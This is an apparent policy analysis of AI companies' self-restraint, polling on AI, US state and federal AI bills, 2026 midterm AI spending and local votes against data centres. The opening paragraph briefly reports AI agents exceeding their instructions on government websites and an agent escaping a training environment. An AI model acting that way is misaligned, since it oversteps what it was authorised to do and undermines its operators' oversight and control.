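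OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, the agents found information from the Securities and Exchange Commission that was already public and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The company later linked the September pause to an agent that had escaped from a training environment, and said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

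These pauses were real restraint, but they followed OpenAI's own accidents. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has reasons to stop that its competitors lack, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses are better evidence that companies respond to their own accidents than that a general belief in the danger makes them hold back.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was meant to secure the model's weights and improve the company's work on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and was not a response to any incident. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls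 for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

The two-lab game rules out unilateral restraint, because a lab that waits while its rival races loses everything. A real company can give up a few weeks without losing the race, so we should expect some unilateral restraint, but only a little.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait, on its own, for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it thought every company should wait. Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step, and the company may lengthen it. For now, the gap roughly measures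 how much restraint depends on binding the other companies too.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced these steps, so investors did not seem to mind. This is weak evidence, since the shares may have risen for other reasons, but it suggests that a short delay may cost a company less than its leaders fear.

Constantin reported in September that David Sacks had advised the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. In the two-lab game, this is good advice if the risk is above 75 per cent, or if it is between 13.3 and 75 per cent and the lab is confident enough that its rival will wait. Otherwise, a lab can expect to do better by ignoring it. For example, if the risk is 10 per cent and the rival races, a lab can expect to lose 2 by waiting or gain 1.25 by racing.

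OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* comes close to the opposite view. It calls for collective action by the labs, together with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier. These measures would serve the same purpose as the fine in the game. If Olson is right that small groups organise more easily than large ones, the few leading labs should find it easier than the public does, but they may still need the government's permission to agree on limits and its power to enforce them.

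In September the US president, Donald Trump, told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. He did agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, and the two countries set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommends measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. These steps might help companies and countries trust one another more, but none of them penalises a company for racing.

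### Why they kept building

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That would be restraint from belief alone, as in the game above 75 per cent, but Anthropic would be the judge of safety.

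Amodei also thinks that Anthropic makes the other companies safer by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that do a company little harm compared with losing good researchers, but less so for long delays, which make it fall behind its competitors. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

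OpenAI gives similar reasons in *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman proposed their limits. They write that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening national security. They also value competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Yet they want shared rules because competition puts cautious labs at a disadvantage. Both claims can be true, but together they mean that OpenAI wants to keep most of the pressure that makes it hard to slow down.

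Critics suspect simpler motives. Karpf points out that when Amodei made his September appeal, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was telling investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that protect them from new competitors. A company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to delay its own training before its rivals had to.

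Both labs in the game race at low risks even if they are completely honest, so the companies' sincerity matters less than it might seem. A sincere company can also set different limits from those the public would choose. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use it. But Anthropic chose the six weeks and the 14 days, and OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were enough to resume training.

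## Does majority opinion about AI become law?

By autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for binding rules, and polls showed that most Americans wanted AI slowed. But a legislature still has to pass such rules, and a governor or president usually has to sign them. Political scientists have measured how often American majorities get the policies they want, which gives some indication of what to expect for AI.

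### What research on responsiveness predicts

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change. Then they estimated the effect of each of these three factors while holding the other two constant.

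Support among middle-income people had almost no effect of its own on whether a policy was adopted. When support among affluent people rose from 20 to 80 per cent, a policy's chance of adoption rose from about 18 to 45 per cent. Interest groups also had a clear effect. Even when about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?*. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies, so most outcomes couldn't show whose opinion the government was following. On the other 185 policies, the affluent got their way 98 times and middle-income people 87 times, or 53 per cent against 47, a gap that could easily be chance. But changes that only the affluent favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that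 only middle-income people favoured.

A newer criticism comes from the political scientist Peter Enns, who discussed it with the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at policies on which income groups differed. Enns argues that this choice can hide the public's influence. One reader of the exchange offered a simple example, which works like this if lawmakers give both groups equal weight:

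| Policy | Middle-income support | Affluent support | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a researcher keeps only B and C, middle-income support rises from 30 to 70 per cent while the chance of passing stays at 50 per cent. Middle-income and affluent people would then both seem to have no influence, although the example gives each group half. Equal influence would also produce roughly the even split of wins that Branham and colleagues found.

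Gelman accepted the point about method but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. Enns's own results still show that a policy is more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than other people do. Both agreed that someone at the 90th percentile is comfortable but not rich, so none of these data measure the influence of billionaires. That is a serious gap for AI, where a few donors gave $25 million each.

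In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in every US state on 39 policies, including abortion and health care, and compared it with state law. Policy responded strongly to opinion, so states with more support for a law were more likely to have it. But policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The match was better on more salient issues, which Lax and Phillips identified by press coverage. Matsusaka (2025) looked at individual votes and found that state legislators sided with majority opinion 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they voted at random.

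These studies disagree about how much the affluent matter, but they support similar predictions for AI. Majority support makes a law more likely to pass, though still not probable, and the process takes years. Gilens and Page's four-year window for opinions polled in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, ends in 2027. If interest groups matter as much as Gilens and Page found, rules that some AI companies support should pass more easily than rules they all oppose. Because blocking a law is easier than passing one, the public should have more success stopping bills it dislikes than passing bills it wants.

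### How large the majority is

In five national polls in 2026, 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of each poll.

| Poll and dates | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
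| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken only about a week apart, and the 22-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error were 3.5 points or less. Both polls asked what companies should do. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for slowing down and an end point, "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS asked only about speed. In the CBS poll 12 per cent wanted development to stop, compared with 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's. News may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI paused training in late September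 after its agents misbehaved on government websites. But AP-NORC polled on almost the same days as Quinnipiac and found 64 per cent.

A poll's wording therefore affects which law it seems to support. A large majority favors making companies prove their systems are safe before they continue, while a smaller majority favors simply going slower. CBS did not find a majority for going slower among Republicans.

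Democrats and Republicans also seem to be moving apart on AI. In the January poll, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. In the autumn polls, they were 22 to 27 points more likely to say it was moving too fast or to want it slower. The questions differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but a wider gap is what one would expect after Democratic candidates took up the issue.

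Americans also want AI policy to promote innovation. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans think the government should give high priority to promoting innovation and to keeping AI under human control. A legislator could vote against a strict safety law and claim, with some justification, to be following public opinion. Voters also had no obvious party to support on this issue. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

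### Whether it decides votes

When 1,502 registered voters were polled in September 2026 on which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of them thought AI was moving too fast, and that Alex Bores's new group had commissioned the poll. The group would have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

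Two months later, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) stated that a majority had named data centres as a top issue.

Both results can be right, because a voter who has to rank 13 issues must put one last, even if they would rate every one a major factor. If the average voter called 8 of the 13 a major factor, the average issue would score 62 per cent, and an issue that scored 56 per cent could easily come last. The exit poll question also included data centres, and it is easier to care about a proposed building that might raise the electricity bill than about AI in general.

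Polls that ask people to name an issue without giving them a list support the lower estimate. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The economy led with 22 per cent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem.

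CBS's exit polling suggests that the issue had little effect on how people who cared about it voted. Most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so for other reasons. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits anger over data centres for Democratic victories. That may be true of a few close races, but these polls cannot show it.

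Campaigns did behave as if AI mattered. Hashim and colleagues found that in almost half of the key House contests, the Democrats' campaign committee told allied groups to mention AI or data centres, usually by attacking Republicans for backing tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising subjects, ahead of crime. One ad in Montana showed Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warning that AI might cause human extinction. But most of the messages were about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, and used AI as an example of each.

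Hashim and colleagues point out that guns and abortion were never among most voters' top five issues, yet enough people have voted on those issues alone to swing elections. It isn't clear that AI has such a group of voters yet. AI gets a lot of press coverage, which makes it salient by Lax and Phillips's measure, but voters seldom name it as an important issue themselves. Public opinion on AI is therefore in a better position to become law than opinion on most obscure regulation, but a worse one than opinion on health care.

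### What two governors removed

In 2024, California came close to giving a public official power over the release of frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. The state attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

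Polls commissioned by an advocacy group that favoured SB 1047 found majority support for the bill in California, and the legislature passed it comfortably. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

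Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Anthropic endorsed this bill. SB 53 kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.1 per cent of what training one frontier model can cost.

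New York followed the same pattern. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

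In both states, legislators voted for a binding limit on release and the governor accepted only disclosure requirements. Both governors were Democrats in states where Democrats hold large majorities, so Republican opposition was not the obstacle. Companies lobbied both governors, but outsiders can't know how much that mattered compared with the governors' own doubts about the bills. The outcome fits the prediction that rules with some industry support pass more easily than rules without it. It also shows that a poll about "regulating AI" is a poor guide, because both laws count as regulation but neither lets anyone stop a model.

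### The fight over pre-emption

In Washington, the companies have mainly sought pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a much larger budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but Blackburn abandoned the agreement within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

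Supporters tried again that autumn by attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law stayed in force.

Industry has also cited the state laws as a reason for federal legislation. After Newsom signed SB 53, a software trade association said Congress should now pass a single national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying that quarter, while Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million.

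These defeats are the clearest case so far of national lawmakers doing what most people wanted on AI. They happened largely because it is hard to pass any law in Congress. The difficulty of passing laws helped the companies when a state bill needed a governor's signature, but it helped their opponents when the companies needed Congress to act. Those opponents included many Republican governors and state attorneys general, who had their own reasons to resist federal control. The defeats kept existing state laws in place but gave the public nothing new.

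### Europe and Britain

The European Union passed a much broader law than any American state has, but has since delayed part of it. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The European Parliament and the member governments then agreed to move most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

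Britain has not passed a comparable law. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but has repeatedly postponed the bill. Yet in a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent of people in Britain said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

Neither the EU nor the UK has anything like a super PAC, so American campaign money cannot fully explain why majorities wait for the laws they want. EU and British leaders worried more about falling behind the United States and China, and companies encouraged that worry.

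### What anyone has enforced

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own safety plan required for models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need those safeguards. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, so the group could not take its complaint to court. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

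The European Union's bans on a few AI practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it has had little time to show whether it will use that power against a leading company.

American officials have so far done more with older laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, featured his lawsuit in his campaign advertising. He used an existing power on an issue that worried voters, and expected them to reward him for it. But the suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, and a court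 that ruled against OpenAI could award damages or order changes to the product without limiting what the company trains next.

### What the money bought

Gage puts midterm spending by super PACs focused on AI at $72.3 million. The $250 million total in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone, nearly as much as all the AI groups spent nationwide. Because most of the $250 million came from crypto and some of the AI money supported regulation, the total overstates what the AI industry spent to stop regulation.

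In fact the groups that favoured stricter rules spent more. Gage attributes $44.4 million to them and $27.9 million to their opponents.

**Leading the Future** led the opponents. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. It had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries, according to Transformer. It wants a single light federal law to replace state rules. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. One was for South Carolina's Senate seat, where estimates of its spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. It finished with more than $20 million unspent.

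Public First led the other side. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit at its centre. The group supported candidates from both parties. Four of its Democrats won, including Wiener, who will bring his experience with SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress. Four of its Republicans lost, and a fifth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, kept his seat.

The groups that Gage calls AI Populists seem to have done best. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance campaigned against ten candidates in November, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so adding their separate totals gives 11.

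These results came in a very good year for Democrats, who won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including their first win in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Two days later, Gage's updated count put their House gains at more than 40 seats. A group that opposed Republicans in close races would have had an excellent record whatever it spent. If each of the nine Republicans had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, and their results were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be 39 per cent. A national swing affects many races at once, so the actual chance would be higher.

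Public First backed candidates in both parties for the same reason, which allows a rough comparison. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so party predicts the result much better than the group's support does. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the only target whose defeat a Democratic wave cannot explain, and one race is too few to learn much from.

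Groups can also raise the share of victories they can announce by choosing easy races. White has documented crypto PACs giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which also earns goodwill. In the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This spending record is good evidence that money could not overcome the swing, but weaker evidence that voters punished candidates for taking it.

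Bores's defeat in June avoids part of this problem because he lost a Democratic primary, where a swing between parties makes no difference. But he had several well-known rivals and outside support of his own, so Leading the Future's money may not have been decisive. Its effect on other politicians probably mattered more. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November. This is plausible even if the wave caused the defeats, because politicians tend to notice who lost and can seldom find out why.

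### The bills before the new Congress

Hashim thinks AI decided few votes in November, outside some local races and ballot measures, but argues that the results may still determine what happens to AI. If so, the public will have gained influence mostly by accident. People who voted because of prices or Trump elected a Congress more willing to regulate AI, and might as easily have elected one less willing.

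Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones, and each would let states keep stronger laws. The table also includes the state laws and a draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately.

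| Law or proposal | Can an official stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes, by suing over an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Not after the governor's amendments | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
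| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, because an advanced model would need approval first | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, and could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court | Under revision |

Politico published Anthropic's draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The company had spent more than anyone else to elect supporters of AI safety rules, but its draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. A month later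 Dario Amodei proposed a stronger law, so the company's position may have changed. Polls showing majority support don't settle these details, because a voter who wants companies to slow down until someone has evaluated their systems could support any of the last four proposals in the table.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Early counts suggested that Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. That looks achievable, since one Republican already backs the strictest of the three bills and others have criticised the industry.

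The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump can veto any federal law, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which even on those counts would require votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and because the companies will soften their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency. Trump's administration has already shown it is willing to stop a model. But in September he refused to put "brakes" on AI, so he seems more likely to accept a law on testing than one limiting the pace of development.

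Even a federal law would leave a good deal of AI regulation to the states. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, possibly alongside a national standard.

Time may be the hardest constraint. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 because of a danger he feared would arrive within six to twelve months.

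## What happened when voters could decide directly

While Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI, Americans in ten states voted directly on data centres on 3 November 2026. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the measures for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia:

| What the measure would do | Number | Legally binding? | Result |
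|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Yes | Passed |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Yes | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Yes | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes | Passed |
| Express opposition | 2 | No | Passed |
| Rezone land or approve plans for a data centre | 6 | Yes, with one partial exception | Defeated |
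| Express support | 7 | No | Defeated |
| Require stricter review of large developments | 1 | Yes | Defeated |

Only the last of the 41 results favoured the industry. Nine of the other 40 votes were advisory, so the public made something like a binding decision about 31 times. Of the 41 votes, 21 took place in Ohio.

These votes were a new tactic. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes the first, held in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a residents' group collected about 1,000 signatures. Sixty-six per cent of voters chose to make the city get their approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to help finance data centres.

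### Trenton's ban

Trenton is a city in south-west Ohio with about 8,200 registered voters. In 2025 it changed its zoning to allow data centres in an industrial district, and then approved a 250-megawatt data centre planned by the property developer Prologis.

Residents of Trenton, Ohio, filed a petition in July 2026 to ban data centres through the city charter. The petition had 336 valid signatures, or about 4 per cent of registered voters, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The city council declined to certify the petition, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered a vote.

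The measure, Issue 17, forbids building data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. It passed with about 80 per cent of the vote. The ban is part of the city charter, which works like a local constitution, so only another public vote can remove it. The council could repeal an ordinary ordinance by itself.

### Wilmington, Ashville and Harwood

Wilmington, also in Ohio, had rezoned four rural residential sites for light industry to make room for a data centre. Voters could uphold or cancel each change, and about 80 per cent chose to cancel, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, so the land stays residential. But the Ohio Supreme Court, which gave Trenton its vote, kept a separate restriction that Wilmington residents had sought off the ballot, Shakur (2026) reports in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*.

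The vote in the village of Ashville probably had less effect than it seemed to. Voters rejected a summary of terms agreed between the village and the data centre company EdgeConneX, though Rogelberg describes it as a vote to completely block a campus already under construction. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains that only four provisions of the summary were legally binding, including one that had the company pay for the village's advisers. Voters told the village council not to proceed on those terms, but their vote does not forbid a data centre.

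The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. Michael Swartz, a software developer, had helped draft the measure after Applied Digital began building a data centre there. Residents had learned of the project only about three weeks before work started, and the mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*.

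Harwood's vote does not show that the town likes data centres. Voters were choosing whether to add a procedure for future projects, which is less attractive than stopping a building they don't want. The measure would not have affected Applied Digital's project, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, also disputed that the vote was a referendum on data centres (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure's supporters blame a campaign against it for the result (Minot Daily News 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

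### Why a vote worked where a poll had not

Most Americans had told pollsters for some time that AI was moving too fast, but this had little effect on federal law. In Trenton, the ban came four months after the petition. Residents did not have to persuade a committee chairman, find 60 senators or avoid a governor's veto, and when their council resisted, a court overruled it.

Maine allows a closer comparison because it tried both routes within a year. Its legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. After the veto, communities around the country turned to ballot measures as an alternative, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. In November, Maine voters passed three local moratoria and one partial ban, and the governor could not veto them.

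This supports the view that the public lacks a formal role in decisions more than it lacks understanding. Nobody had to teach Trenton's voters about loss of control first. It also supports the view that organising matters, since somebody had to collect the signatures and go to court. But the organising cost far less than a national campaign. A group of 336 people who live near a building site can find one another, and each has a lot at stake, which counts against Mancur Olson's pessimism about collective action.

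### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Opponents choose where to hold these votes, and presumably choose places where they expect to win, so their record can overstate how widely the public agrees with them. Gallup found in 2026 that about 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. If opposition averages 70 per cent across towns, with a standard deviation of 10 points, opponents would be expected to lose in only about one of 41 towns picked at random. The 40 victories are therefore consistent with three in ten people not objecting to data centres, even before allowing for the organisers' choice of towns.

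The reasons people gave were also mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* adds air pollution. Some voters did have AI in mind, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions concern about how fast companies are building AI infrastructure.

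No measure let voters decide whether a company should test a model before releasing it, or whether it should train one at all. Trenton's ban depends on how much power a building draws, so it applies equally to frontier training runs, video services and cryptocurrency mines. We can't tell from these votes how the same people would have voted on model safety. Fewer of them might have turned out to vote on an abstract danger, and the companies would have had much more reason to spend money opposing the measure.

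A local ban is also easy to carry out, because the town only has to refuse a permit. A law on frontier models needs inspectors, tests and someone who can interpret the results. The votes are good evidence that a binding right lets the public stop something, but much weaker evidence that it would let the public manage AI.

### What has happened to the projects

By early December, the November votes had affected plans more than construction:

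| Project | What voters decided | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Prologis, Trenton | Ban above 25 megawatts | Building continued in mid-November; Prologis is suing the city |
| Amazon, on 600 acres that Trenton planned to annex | The same ban | The vote blocked the annexation plan |
| Possible Amazon project, Sunbury, Ohio | Ban at 25 megawatts or more | Its fate was unclear after the vote |
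| EdgeConneX, Ashville | Rejected the summary of terms | The summary had been mostly non-binding, so the vote alone does not stop the project |
| Applied Digital, Harwood | Rejected stricter reviews | The measure could not have affected it |

*Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reported the end of the annexation plan on election night. The Trenton vote is the clearest case of voters changing what a company could do.

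The Prologis project is harder to stop because the company had already started it. Prologis sued in federal court on 12 November, nine days after the vote. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that the company is claiming "vested rights". This doctrine allows an owner who has obtained valid permits and spent heavily in reliance on them to finish a project under the old rules. Prologis says it received a zoning certificate in December 2025 and has spent more than $42 million. Knobel (2026), in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*, reported that work on the site was continuing four days after the company sued.

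The city has said it will defend the ban, but it approved the project, and its council tried to keep the ban off the ballot. On 19 November, residents asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban*). Whatever the city intends, the residents' concern about its incentives is reasonable, because enforcing the voters' decision depends on officials who had wanted a different one.

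Developers elsewhere have already benefited from similar arguments. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a judge exempted a 750-megawatt project from a one-year moratorium after the developer had spent $11 million on it, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its zoning in October 2026, but its planning commission approved a data centre 5–0 in November because the developers had applied under the old rules. Residents therefore do best if they vote before a company has its permits. Where officials negotiate in secret, as they did in Harwood, residents may not learn of a project in time to vote on it.

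### What a local ban controls

A company that one town refuses can still train the same model elsewhere, and its customers will not notice where the computers are.

Companies find it harder to relocate if neighbouring communities also object. On 7 December the trustees of St. Clair Township, in the same county as Trenton, also banned data centres, possibly stopping a large Amazon development (Barrier 2026, *St. Clair Township trustees vote to ban data centers*). Ohio already had about 125 local moratoria before the November votes. If enough places refuse, companies will pay more for land and power and wait longer for them.

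Estimates differ on how much moratoria delay data centre construction. Goldman Sachs has warned that they could affect about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects in October and found that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity were in areas with moratoria, but only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or came at the wrong time.

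The two figures are compatible, because a moratorium can apply to an area without delaying the projects in it. In SemiAnalysis's count, about 11 per cent of the capacity in affected areas faced a delay. If the same share applied to Goldman's 45 per cent, about 5 per cent of planned capacity would be delayed.

If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a rough calculation suggests that a 5 per cent shortfall would put it about 16 days behind plan, and a 45 per cent shortfall about six months behind. A six-month delay would matter a great deal if researchers used the time well, but it would be that long only if every affected project disappeared and nobody replaced it. Companies short of computing power might also protect the training of their newest models and cut cheaper services instead.

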